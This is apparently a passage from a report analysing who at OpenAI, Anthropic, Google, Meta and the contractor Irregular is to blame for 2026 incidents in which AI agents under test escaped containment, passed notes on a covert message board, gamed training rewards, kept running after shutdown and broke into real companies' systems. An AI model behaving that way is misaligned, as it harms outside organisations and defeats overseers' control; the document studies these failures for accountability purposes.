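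The criminal investigation was still a probe into possible charges in late September, according to *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* (Kveglis, 2026). Prosecutors would have to prove different things depending on the offence they choose. To convict OpenAI of helping the gunman, they would normally need a person who knew what he was planning and meant to help. ChatGPT exchanged the messages with him, but criminal law doesn't treat software as having a guilty mind, so prosecutors would have to show that somebody at OpenAI had that knowledge and intent, and then attribute both to the company. A charge based on extreme carelessness would be easier to prove, because it could concern how people at OpenAI designed and monitored ChatGPT.

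OpenAI denies that ChatGPT is responsible for the crime. In a private suit over the same shooting, it argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defence is weaker in the Tumbler Ridge cases, where staff had reviewed the account. Uthmeier has also called for new criminal penalties for corporations whose chatbots take part in crimes, which suggests he may doubt that existing law is enough.

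### The five questions

1. *What did the adopted rules and decisions say?* The rule was to tell the police about imminent and credible risks. The decision was to close the account and tell nobody. Whether the decision broke the rule depends mainly on what "imminent" meant and what the messages said.
2. *What aim did the settled practice serve?* This isn't known. One decision can't show whether OpenAI usually put privacy, its reputation or public safety first.
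3. *What did senior managers know and decide?* OpenAI says that it considered a referral, so somebody with the authority to refuse one presumably knew about the account. The plaintiffs allege that this was Lehane or somebody under him, with Altman's approval. Kwon denies that Lehane was involved.
4. *What did the board know, and what should it have asked?* The allegations concern executives, and directors wouldn't normally hear about a single account. But they should have asked how many referrals the investigators had recommended and who could refuse them. The board's safety committee mostly reviews model releases, so it is possible that no director was responsible for this.
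5. *Who had the authority to stop the activity and did not use it?* Here that means the authority to make the call. Whoever refused the referral had it, and so did Altman. If the plaintiffs are right, the investigators could only recommend. One of them could have telephoned the police anyway, probably at the risk of losing their job, and Skerker's exception for terrible outcomes might have justified it if they were sure enough of the danger.

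## OpenAI and the Hugging Face breach: knowledge split across teams

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The models ran as agents, working through long tasks on their own with ordinary computer tools. Some of them got out of their closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers.

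In May and June, OpenAI staff noticed agents getting round their restrictions, and the tests continued. By OpenAI's account, the leaders who dealt with a serious incident in early July didn't know what other staff had already seen. The dispute in the Tumbler Ridge case is instead about whether somebody overruled the people who saw the danger.

### The decisions by date

OpenAI's technical report on the breach, published in August, mostly describes what the agents did, but it also gives the dates of the main staff decisions. The "message board" in this table was a place inside a shared internal service where agents had begun leaving notes for one another, which nobody at OpenAI had intended.

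| Date (2026) | What staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | OpenAI reports no action |
| 27 June | Responders to a security alert traced it to agents in a hacking test and found the message board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 5–6 July | The shared service had crashed, and responders found that someone or something had gained an administrator's control of it | They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and closed the weakness |
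| 7 July | Nothing new that OpenAI reports | They resumed the hacking tests |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Another alert led back to the same kind of test | Responders began stopping the tests within six hours |
| 20 July | Evidence linked OpenAI's agents to the break-in | OpenAI blocked the test entirely and told Hugging Face |
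| 21–29 July | One copy of a related model was still running after the others had stopped | OpenAI disclosed the incident, then shut down the research model and its relatives |

OpenAI recognised its own part in the breach almost by accident. Willison points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI had found some credentials and asked Hugging Face to cancel them, then learned that Hugging Face had already done so because of the break-in.

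Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), a group connected with Princeton, read the same record more harshly. In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, they describe 64 days of operational failures, from 26 May to 29 July. According to OpenAI, on-call staff judged in June that the test could go on. The group calls this overriding an alert. They also call the July repairs partial and stress that OpenAI chose to resume. "Overriding" seems a little strong, because the responders did investigate the alert and find its source, although they drew the wrong conclusion.

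The Princeton account is less fair than OpenAI's in two places. Its entry for 27 June lists about 1,200 agents exchanging over 70,000 messages, but those figures appear to come from an outside review covering 7 to 13 July, so they don't describe what responders could have seen in June. The account also leaves out that OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July and had blocked new ones by the next day. The delay from the first sighting to 19 July was 54 days, which is still nearly eight weeks.

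The outside review can't settle much of this. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period was sensible for studying how the agents behaved, but it began on the day the tests resumed. The review therefore left out the May sighting, the June advice and the July repairs, and outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's account of them.

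### Whether the company knew

OpenAI says that on 5 and 6 July the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for incident response. Yet by its own account, responders had found the board in the same internal service eight days earlier, on 27 June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that another team had seen it a month before that. So the information did not get from one team to another, and it also seems not to have got from on-call staff to the leaders of incident response.

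"Not apparent" could mean that nobody told the leaders, in which case most of the fault lies with the reporting arrangements. It could also mean that somebody sent them a summary that mentioned the message board in one line among many, and they didn't read it or didn't see why it mattered. In that case the leaders deserve more of the blame.

The missing information probably affected the decision to resume. The leaders had found a weakness in the shared service and closed it, which is a reasonable response to an isolated fault. Someone who also knew that agents had reached the internet by another route in May, and had been sharing what they found, would have had reason to expect them to find another weakness, as they did in July. NASA's engineers had similarly looked for a local cause each time an O-ring came back damaged.

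Even so, what the leaders already knew was alarming. They evidently suspected the agents, since they cancelled the agents' credentials. A test that was supposed to be sealed off had apparently ended with agents in control of a system that many other projects used. The tests were running again two days after the incident was opened, but the leaders could have kept them paused until someone had established how long the problem had been going on. A search of recent alerts about the same service should have turned up the one from 27 June.

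The American doctrine of collective knowledge treats a company as knowing the sum of what its staff know. By that standard, OpenAI knew by 6 July that agents had repeatedly got past their restrictions, that they were passing information to each other, and that some had reached the internet. It therefore knew that its containment was failing, but not that agents would break into another company, because nobody at OpenAI seems to have believed this before 20 July.

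Some of what OpenAI now reports about May was also discovered only later. For instance, agents had already used other people's exposed credentials on Hugging Face's site on 26 May, but OpenAI doesn't say that any of its staff noticed at the time. What investigators found in the logs in August shouldn't be counted as something OpenAI knew in May.

The company was probably negligent all the same. The evidence was in its own records, and its bad reporting lines don't excuse it.

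### Who answers for the missing channel

The team that saw the agents in May may have done nothing wrong. OpenAI doesn't identify the team or say whether it told anyone. If the team reported what it saw and got no reply, it did what it should have. If it told no one, its fault depends on whether the company had given it a way to report what it saw. OpenAI admits that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and in August it promised to "clarify decision rights" over misbehaving agents. That suggests staff hadn't been sure who was supposed to decide.

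The on-call staff in June made a judgment that turned out badly. But people on call usually have to answer a narrow question, such as whether an outsider is attacking the network. An agent probing a network during a hacking test could easily have looked like part of the test. OpenAI says that these staff "advised" letting it run, which suggests that somebody else, whom OpenAI doesn't identify, could have rejected the advice.

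Thompson would look for the people who had the knowledge and power to fix a defective structure. Here that means whoever was responsible for the incident process and left it unchanged while the models became better at hacking. In the New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), reprinted in full in DT Next, employees said that Greg Brockman, the president, and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many day-to-day security decisions, while Sam Altman wasn't closely involved. If so, Brockman and Stuckey were in a position to create the missing channel. But the employees' description is general, and it doesn't show that either man knew about the May sighting or approved the restart.

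Altman's distance from security doesn't clear him of blame either. A chief executive can reasonably delegate security, but should make sure the people he delegates it to will hear about serious trouble. Nobody has published evidence about what Altman asked them.

### The warning about release dates

The New York Times also reports that, months before the breach, two employees emailed top executives to say that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during testing. Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures.

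The newspaper, which is suing OpenAI over copyright, saw messages between the employees and executives, but it doesn't quote the emails or name the executives who replied. Drew Pusateri, a spokesman for OpenAI, said the company takes security concerns seriously, has internal channels for them, and has slowed some development while it strengthens its defences. He acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security. His reply, as reported, doesn't address the exchange about release dates.

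If the newspaper's account is right, these executives may have been reckless and not just negligent, because they had heard a warning and went ahead to save time. The public hasn't seen the details needed to judge how far the two emails support that charge.

An investigator would first want to know which risk the employees described. The newspaper reports that they were worried about monitoring to gauge how sophisticated the models were and to secure them. Securing a model can mean keeping thieves from copying it, and an executive who accepts a risk of theft hasn't accepted a risk that agents will attack other companies. It would be far more damaging if one of the emails warned that an agent could reach the internet without anyone noticing for days.

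Blame also depends on when a warning was given and who received it. A warning in June, after agents had already got out, should have been taken more seriously than one given in the winter about an earlier model. A warning is a stronger reason to blame an executive who could have delayed the tests than one who could only pass it on.

Insisting on a release date in her reply shows that the schedule mattered to the executive, but not what she thought about the danger. She may have believed that the closed environment made closer monitoring unnecessary. If she said so in her reply and had some basis for it, she was negligent at most. If she conceded that an agent might get out and attack someone, but told the employees to carry on because of the launch date, that would be good evidence of recklessness. A reply that mentioned only the date would be harder to judge, though refusing even to consider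 a specific warning comes close to wilful blindness.

OpenAI's technical report seems to support the employees' complaint. Before the breach, the company already monitored the written reasoning its models produce as they work, but mainly for agents that helped its staff write code, and less for research tests. It now says that its expanded monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. If the employees were asking for something like this, their position resembles that of the ferry captains who asked for warning lights. Someone would still have had to act on the alert, though, and an alert in June had not been enough.

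Other reports suggest that OpenAI habitually put speed ahead of security. Employees told the newspaper that for months executives had dismissed their questions about testing or acted on them too slowly. In July the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into OpenAI's systems. Stuckey wrote that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths, though he later apologised and OpenAI paid them $6,500. Some staff had raised concerns about security before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026).

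These reports cover several different risks, and nearly all come from people who felt OpenAI had ignored them. As with the shuttle flights, an investigator would also need to examine the warnings OpenAI acted on before concluding that its settled practice was to put release dates first.

### The dispute over "rogue" agents

OpenAI says that the agents' actions were an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the test. It calls the breach the first known case of a group of automated agents mounting an attack without authorisation. *On the Loose* (2026), by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, goes further, calling the breach an early example of an AI system that has "gone rogue", because the agents entered another company's network without any human knowing or approving.

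Several critics object to the word "rogue". Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, thinks it treats software as a person and obscures more important issues. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, blames self-serving hype for steering regulators towards the wrong fixes. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues worry most about the investigations, because officials who begin by asking why the models behaved as they did, instead of what managers decided, may end up making the company's defence for it.

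It is possible to accept what both sides say about the facts.

Nobody directed the break-in, but people at OpenAI made the decisions that allowed it. If a farmer's bull has broken out twice and he puts it back in the same field with only one plank mended, he is to blame when it breaks out again, even though he didn't direct it. The word "rogue" is misleading when it suggests that such an escape was a surprise.

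Nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target, and critics overstate their case when they treat everything a model does as simply the result of human decisions. But the agents' behaviour was less independent of the company than "rogue" implies. OpenAI later found in its training records that agents had sometimes earned good scores by getting into parts of a system they weren't supposed to use, and that this became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. The hacking test may have made this behaviour worse. No model has solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those 198 may be impossible. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among the unsolved ones.

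This was a regular effect of how OpenAI trained and tested its models, but it wasn't an aim, just as Keeley's polluting factory doesn't aim to dirty the river. The company would presumably have corrected it if anyone had noticed, so the fault lies in not noticing.

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues also say there is no evidence that the agents couldn't be controlled. OpenAI's restrictions failed several times, but when its responders decided on 19 July to stop the tests, they had the tests blocked by the next day. They could probably have done the same in June.

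### Why the law on hacking doesn't fit

OpenAI deliberately ran these tests without the filters that block dangerous hacking work in its products, because a blocked model would look less capable than it is. This is a good reason, since a developer can't choose suitable safeguards without knowing what a model can do. The closed environment was supposed to make up for the missing filters. Uber reasoned similarly when it disabled the car's own emergency braking and relied on the operator.

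After the breach, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to break into the surrounding systems during the same test. Adding the instructions and software from ordinary ChatGPT could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. By running the original test without them, the company had given up a lot of protection and relied more on the closed environment being secure.

OpenAI as an organisation intended the reduced safeguards, because it adopted them as a policy, had a reason for them and applied them repeatedly. It didn't intend the breach, since that served none of its aims and spoiled the test results.

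This distinction matters because the main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who *intentionally* access a computer without authorisation. Even its provisions on reckless damage require intentional access. A commentator quoted by KQED described an attack like this one as a likely criminal violation of the Act. That would be easy to accept if a human hacker had done it, but no OpenAI employee is known to have intended the access or been aware of it at the time. There is therefore no guilty employee whose crime could be attributed to the company under the vicarious rule, and collective knowledge can't supply the missing intent.

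Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* calls this "a crime in substance but not in law" and proposes a new offence for companies. A forum post, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, proposes a simpler remedy. Courts would ask whether the AI had the necessary intent and, if so, treat the company as though it had committed the act.

That proposal treats the agent like an employee under the vicarious rule, and it has the same drawback. A developer that had sealed its tests very well but been unlucky would be as guilty as one that had let them run after two warnings. Courts would also have to decide whether software can intend anything, when philosophers still disagree about whether companies can. An offence based on organisational fault, like Britain's corporate manslaughter law, would be fairer.

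Civil claims for negligence avoid this problem. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that a court can sometimes infer fault from the circumstances without examining how a system works internally, as it might when a self-driving car runs a red light (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, Axios, 2026). An agent under test that turns up inside another company's network looks like a similar case.

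### The dismissal of three safety staff

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the breach, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

OpenAI said that the dismissed safety team members had mishandled sensitive information and broken its trust. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*, the company later described a pattern of misconduct but didn't disclose the specific reasons or connect the dismissals with METR or the breach.

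The three dismissed employees give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR. He says talking to METR was his job. Wang says the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff hadn't removed it when she asked. In a joint letter, the three denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model. They also feared that the company would use their dismissal to justify giving outside auditors less access.

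Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues think it is significant that OpenAI dismissed researchers who had raised alarms. The public evidence doesn't justify that conclusion yet, since a researcher can raise an alarm and also break a rule about confidential information. It would help to know which rules OpenAI thinks each of them broke, and whether it has dismissed others for breaking the same ones.

The dismissals came more than two months after the breach, so they are weak evidence of who was to blame for it. They matter more for whether staff will raise the next warning. The letter describes current employees as afraid to speak. Staff who don't know what their colleagues did wrong can't easily tell what is safe to report. OpenAI had just learned that important observations weren't reaching its leaders, so it had a particular reason to explain the dismissals, at least to its own staff.

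### Who can now stop a test

OpenAI has changed its rules so that serious alerts reach staff at any hour and whoever receives one can end the experiment. The same changes introduced the 30-minute limit for showing that an alert is false. In August, OpenAI was also building tools to stop all tests of a given kind at once and to end tests automatically if nobody answers an alert.

The rules would be more useful if they covered what happened in June, when the alert concerned suspicious activity inside the network and a responder might again have classed it as an ordinary part of a hacking test. OpenAI plans to list behaviour that staff must escalate, including attempts to get round boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. Under such a list, the message board alone should have been enough to require escalation.

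The plan was less definite about restarting. It included a commitment to decide who approves restarting a stopped activity, but it named no one. The decision to resume on 7 July did more harm than any delay in stopping, and restart decisions are the most exposed to pressure from a release date. It would be better to name one person who must approve a restart and must first read every earlier alert about the same system.

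By late September OpenAI had disclosed that its latest model had got past new safeguards and reached the internet, according to DT Next's reprint. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and then said it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, because of security concerns its researchers had raised. The safeguards had failed again, but this time the company held back a product. That is real evidence of a change in its aims, although regulators and the press were watching closely at the time.

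### The official investigations

According to Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, by early November the breach had led to inquiries by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general and, separately, the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida. California's attorney general had served a subpoena. In August, more than a dozen states had asked OpenAI to preserve its documents.

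These investigators can demand the records that METR and Redwood weren't asked to examine. The most useful would be the record of the June alert, the messages that approved the restart, and the two employees' emails with the replies. Moody also raises the question of when OpenAI learned that its agents had taken over an outside website in May. The agents used the site, an old German-language wiki, to exchange messages, and the company seems to have known about this for months before it became public in September. If anyone there knew before 7 July, the decision to resume would look much closer to recklessness.

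The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board has overseen the company's own review, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). That gives directors a reason to ask hard questions, but they are poorly placed to judge whether they should have asked them earlier.

### The five questions

1. *What did the adopted rules and decisions say?* The tests were supposed to run in a closed environment, with the usual filters off. Staff decided in June to let a test continue, and in July to resume testing. OpenAI doesn't describe any clear rule about who had to stop a test when agents got out.
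2. *What aim did the settled practice serve?* It served keeping the tests running and repairing weaknesses as they appeared. If the New York Times is right about the executives' reply, it also served release dates.
3. *What did senior managers know and decide?* The leaders of the July response knew that the shared service had been taken over, but not, according to OpenAI, about the message board. Some executives had reportedly received a warning about monitoring and put the schedule first. Nobody has shown that they expected an attack on another company.
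4. *What did the board know, and what should it have asked?* OpenAI doesn't say whether directors heard about the incidents before 20 July. A weak second-hand account, UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years*, has staff warning an earlier board about security before ChatGPT's launch. The present directors should have asked how often agents had got out of their test environments, and who could stop a test when they did.
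5. *Who had the authority to stop the activity and did not use it?* The on-call staff, or whoever took their advice, could presumably have stopped the test in June. The people who approved the restart on 7 July had the clearest opportunity, because the tests were already off and they only had to leave them off.

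## Anthropic, Google and Meta: policy changes and tests run by a contractor

As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, nobody there decided that its agents should be able to leave their test environment. Anthropic, however, deliberately changed its safety rules in February 2026, when it withdrew a promise to stop work if its safeguards weren't good enough. In July it disclosed a failure similar to OpenAI's, in which its model Claude broke into three organisations' systems during tests that should have had no connection to the internet. A contractor called Irregular had built those tests, and models from Google and Meta broke into other companies in tests by the same firm.

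### The promise to pause

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined levels of dangerous ability and the protections each level required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped that commitment. It relies instead on a safety roadmap and risk reports, and provides for outside review of the reports. An appendix covers commitments related to competitors. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

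It is fairly clear who had to agree to changes under the version of the policy then in force. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the executive who oversees the policy) proposed them, and the board approved them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of Anthropic's directors.

Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one careful developer stops while the others carry on, the least careful ones will set the pace and the world may be less safe. This sounds like the excuse Thompson rejected, that somebody else would have done it anyway. Anthropic made the stronger claim that stopping alone would make things worse, not just make no difference. But that claim is also harder to check, and Anthropic earns money by not stopping.

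The newsletter Transformer called its report on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*. One objection to the change is that a promise to stop matters most when competitors haven't stopped, since a company with a comfortable lead gives up little by waiting. Anthropic can reply that it had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and had warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. Another objection is that with a fixed threshold, somebody has to decide what to do when a model reaches it. Without a fixed threshold, a company can accept a series of small increases in risk, as NASA did with the O-rings.

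### What the change shows about intent

Evidence of an organisation's intent is rarely this clear. The people with the authority to change the rule did so through the company's own procedure and published the result, so an investigator doesn't have to infer the aim from a run of launches or ask whether a message reached the right person. French's account fits this case without adjustment. The directors may have had different private motives, but each of them could read what they were approving.

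Anthropic intended to end its obligation to pause, which isn't the same as intending never to pause. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April. It also stopped its hacking tests in July, as soon as it found signs of the break-ins, and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. These pauses were much smaller than the one the old policy could have required, but they are evidence against the idea that the company had decided to put speed first whatever happened.

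If anyone deserves blame for the new policy, it is the people who proposed and approved it. A researcher who kept training models in March was following a rule she hadn't written. If the directors had good grounds for believing the argument about competition, their choice was defensible, even if it turns out badly. But if they mainly wanted to protect revenue and cited competition publicly, they would be at fault for the decision and for misrepresenting the reason for it.

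Anthropic deserves some credit for doing this openly, because people who relied on the pledge could object or leave. OpenAI's alignment researchers had no such notice about their computing power. Still, anyone who joined Anthropic because of the pledge has a reasonable complaint.

Anthropic's changelog lists four more versions of the policy between 2 April and 8 July. A policy that changes about once a month shows what a company intends now but is a poor guide to what the company will intend when a very dangerous model arrives.

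### What happened in the tests

Irregular builds imitation computer networks and tests whether AI models can attack them. In the exercises that went wrong, the model had to find a piece of information hidden on a made-up organisation's network.

Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it stopped all its hacking tests that day and had found the three incidents by the next day. They involved six of the 141,006 test runs it searched, and the earliest dated from April. In the most serious, Claude got into a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

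The search missed a fourth incident, in January, when a Claude model broke into a real organisation's systems. Nobody at Anthropic knew about it until about seven months later, in August, when the company found it while gathering records for an outside review by METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to its later assessment.

| Developer | When the breaches happened | How the developer learned of them | When the public learned |
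|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January 2026, and from April | Its own searches in July and August | 30 July, and September for the fourth |
| Google | May 2026 | Irregular told it in late July | 18 September |
| Meta | Date not public | Irregular told it in late July | 5 August |

The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports Irregular's confirmation that all the breaches had the same underlying cause, and that it had told the developers in late July. Anthropic had told Irregular on 27 July, so Google and Meta probably found out because Anthropic had gone looking. (OpenAI had an incident in an Irregular test too, separate from the Hugging Face breach.)

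Irregular and Anthropic each contributed to the failure. Irregular's environment had live internet access, which should have been off. In one scenario, its engineers gave the imaginary company a name that matched a real website's address. Anthropic set no limits on where Claude could search, and told Claude it had no internet access, which implied that the real systems it reached were simulated.

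Anthropic attributes this to a "misunderstanding" between the two firms, but neither has explained what it thought the other had agreed to. They could easily have misunderstood each other, because some of these tests need internet access. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* points out that real attackers use the internet, so a test without it can be less realistic.

### What a developer can hand over

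A developer has good reasons to hire an outside firm to build and run a test, since the firm may know more about hacking and has less interest in a flattering result. The developer still has a duty to check that the test is safe for everyone else, because it creates much of the danger by supplying the model and deciding to remove its safeguards. The trade publication BTW Media makes the same point, that using an outside tester does not outsource responsibility.

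Relying on a specialist can still be a good excuse, but only if the choice of specialist was sensible, the instructions were clear, an ordinary check wouldn't have found the fault, and there were no warning signs. Suppose a landlord hires a qualified fitter to install a boiler and tells her what he needs, but a valve inside it turns out to be faulty. He has a good excuse if he couldn't have found the fault himself, but not if he smelled gas and did nothing.

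The developers probably chose sensibly in hiring Irregular, which specialised in this work and had four of the largest developers as customers. But each of them may have been reassured by the others' trust in Irregular and done no checks of its own.

Their excuse is weaker on the other points. Anthropic admits to a misunderstanding about the most important setting in the test. Checking whether a machine can reach the internet doesn't take rare expertise. Anthropic also had the transcripts, and once it looked, it found three incidents in about a day. US Representative Casar's office wrote to Anthropic that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

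Anthropic had some warning as well. In April its security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and used its own models to look for weaknesses in its own closed environments. Anthropic said this work missed "third-party evaluations above all". At the same time, it was sending similar models, with their safeguards reduced, into a contractor's environments.

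That looks like negligence rather than recklessness, since there is no sign that anyone at Anthropic knew the connection was open. Google and Meta also look negligent by the same standard, though there is less evidence. Both sent models to Irregular, and neither seems to have noticed a break-in until Irregular reported it. They would have a better excuse if Irregular had assured them in writing that the environment was sealed and they had tested a sample of it themselves.

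Irregular has a duty of its own, because it ran the environment. It says that the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and were hard to spot in logs full of attacks the models were supposed to make. This helps explain why nobody noticed the break-ins, but not why nobody checked the connection beforehand. Justin Elze of the consultancy TrustedSec said it seemed "like a problem you would have solved before offering your testing services", according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*.

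Irregular's better excuse is that it typically had only 48 to 72 hours to return results, and a typical job involved thousands of simulations. The developers deserve more of the blame if they set that deadline to protect their release dates, but not if Irregular offered it to win customers. Either way, Irregular could have said that three days was too short.

The contractor's fault doesn't necessarily reduce the developer's. In *Honeywill and Stein v Larkin* (1934), a company hired photographers to take pictures inside a theatre, and their flash powder started a fire. The English Court of Appeal held that the company was liable to the theatre's owners, because the work was too dangerous for it to pass on the duty to take precautions. But the company could recover the money from the photographers. Courts have since applied this rule narrowly, and it is unclear whether they would extend it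 to tests of AI models. The rule seems about right morally, because an outsider whose systems Claude broke into shouldn't have to work out which of two firms forgot to check.

### How the companies described their own part

Meta's statement, which Willison (2026) quotes from CNN, blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", the contractor. The statement is accurate about the cause but doesn't address whether Meta should have caught the mistake. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) cites a report in The Information that the model had altered the other company's internal environment. NPR (2026) reported that Meta wouldn't give more detail about what its model did, though Fortune (2026) reported that it promised a "full retrospective". The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta that "misconfigurations" with testing partners were "unacceptable when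 the stakes are this high".

Google said nothing publicly for about seven weeks, until The Wall Street Journal reported the breaches. Google had told the three affected companies, and it says it notified the authorities. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Google thought the incidents didn't warrant public disclosure because they had caused no harm. It also didn't count them as misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions, because Gemini stopped each time it detected that it had broken into a real service.

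Neither reason is very strong. The amount of harm is a bad measure of fault, as Feinberg's drunk drivers show, and an open connection that did no damage in May might have done a great deal in June. The argument about stopping is weak because a model that stops once may not do so again. Anthropic pointed out in July that its newest model had stopped on realising that its target was real, but when its researchers later restarted the model from points in the same run, it carried on attacking in most of the repeats. Anthropic now says the original outcome may have been lucky. Google may have done similar experiments, but three runs that ended well aren't enough to show that Gemini would normally stop.

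Anthropic gave the fullest account, and its first version was too kind to itself. In July it said that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model, since Claude believed the targets were part of a simulation. It has since withdrawn that claim. It now thinks that the models, and Mythos 5 especially, explained away good evidence that they were on the real internet, and were willing to do harm in order to finish a task. The correction affects who is to blame. An open connection is largely Irregular's mistake, but Irregular didn't train Claude, so the more the model's own behaviour contributed, the larger Anthropic's part becomes. (Anthropic calls this behaviour "recklessness", but the word describes the model and is not an admission that any manager was reckless.)

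Irregular's account is the hardest to use. The Record's critics noted that it gave no dates, no total number of incidents and no names of people responsible for the fixes. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, found three different explanations for the matching name, only one of which can be right for this test: a failure of process, an unavoidable limit, and a website that might have appeared later. Irregular also said it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", although Google's breaches weren't yet public.

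The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, set a better example in August when it reported unsanctioned activity in its own tests. It named the models, said how many incidents there were and when it detected them, and committed to an independent review. Anthropic's agreement with METR is also promising. It covers records from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information, whereas OpenAI limited its outside review to a single week.

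### Blameless reviews and named managers

Anthropic wrote that, in keeping with a "blameless postmortem culture", it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Engineers call a review blameless when it looks for causes without punishing whoever made the mistake, so that people will speak honestly. This is sensible for the person who left a connection open, because she is likely to know the most about how it happened and will say less if she expects to lose her job.

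By accepting responsibility, Anthropic showed outsiders that the company regards the checking as its job. Meta's statement didn't show whether Meta takes the same view. But "ours" doesn't distinguish the person who wrote Claude's instructions from the executive who decided what the April security work would cover. Somebody with authority either left contractors' tests out of that work or never considered them, and if Anthropic's review assigns responsibility only to "we", it makes no distinction between this decision and a junior engineer's slip.

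In its August post, Anthropic describes the incidents as "a failure of operational security", and later says that its internal security wasn't a contributing factor. The two statements are compatible, because the models didn't need to break out of anything at Anthropic. But the second encourages readers to attribute the failure to the contractor, even though Anthropic admits in the same post that it had overlooked contractors' tests.

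A company can keep a review blameless for junior staff and still identify the post responsible for a decision. It might say, for example, that the head of security approved the scope of the April work and must from now on confirm that a contractor's environment is sealed. Anthropic's new rules for outside testers are specific about most things, including a check of the environment before every test and a human who receives alerts, but they don't name anyone at Anthropic who must make sure the contractor did the check.

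### The five questions

1. *What did the adopted rules and decisions say?* Anthropic's old policy told it to pause without adequate safeguards, and the board's decision removed that rule. The tests were supposed to run without internet access. Anthropic asked contractors to verify this before every test only after the breaches.
2. *What aim did the settled practice serve?* It served getting models tested quickly before release. Irregular worked to deadlines of two or three days, and Anthropic usually reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.
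3. *What did senior managers know and decide?* Anthropic's chief executive knew exactly what the new policy removed. No public evidence shows that an executive at any of the developers knew about the open connection before late July. Google's managers did know about its breaches from then on, and decided not to announce them.
4. *What did the board know, and what should it have asked?* Anthropic's directors had to approve the change of policy. They should have asked what would now force a decision if a model became too dangerous for its safeguards. There is little public evidence of what any of the three boards knew about contractors' tests. Each should have asked who checked them, particularly when the models ran without their usual protections.
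5. *Who had the authority to stop the activity and did not use it?* Anthropic's board could have kept the pledge. Any of the developers could have refused to send a model to Irregular until someone had tested the connection, and Irregular could have closed it. Anthropic did stop its tests on the day it found the problem, but it had been able to look for one since January.

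## Rules that name the responsible person in advance

After most of these failures, outsiders couldn't be sure whose job it had been to pass on an alert or check a contractor's internet connection. A regulator can avoid much of this uncertainty by making companies assign such duties to named people in advance. If something goes wrong, an investigator can start by asking what the named person did about the duty, without first working out what anyone intended.

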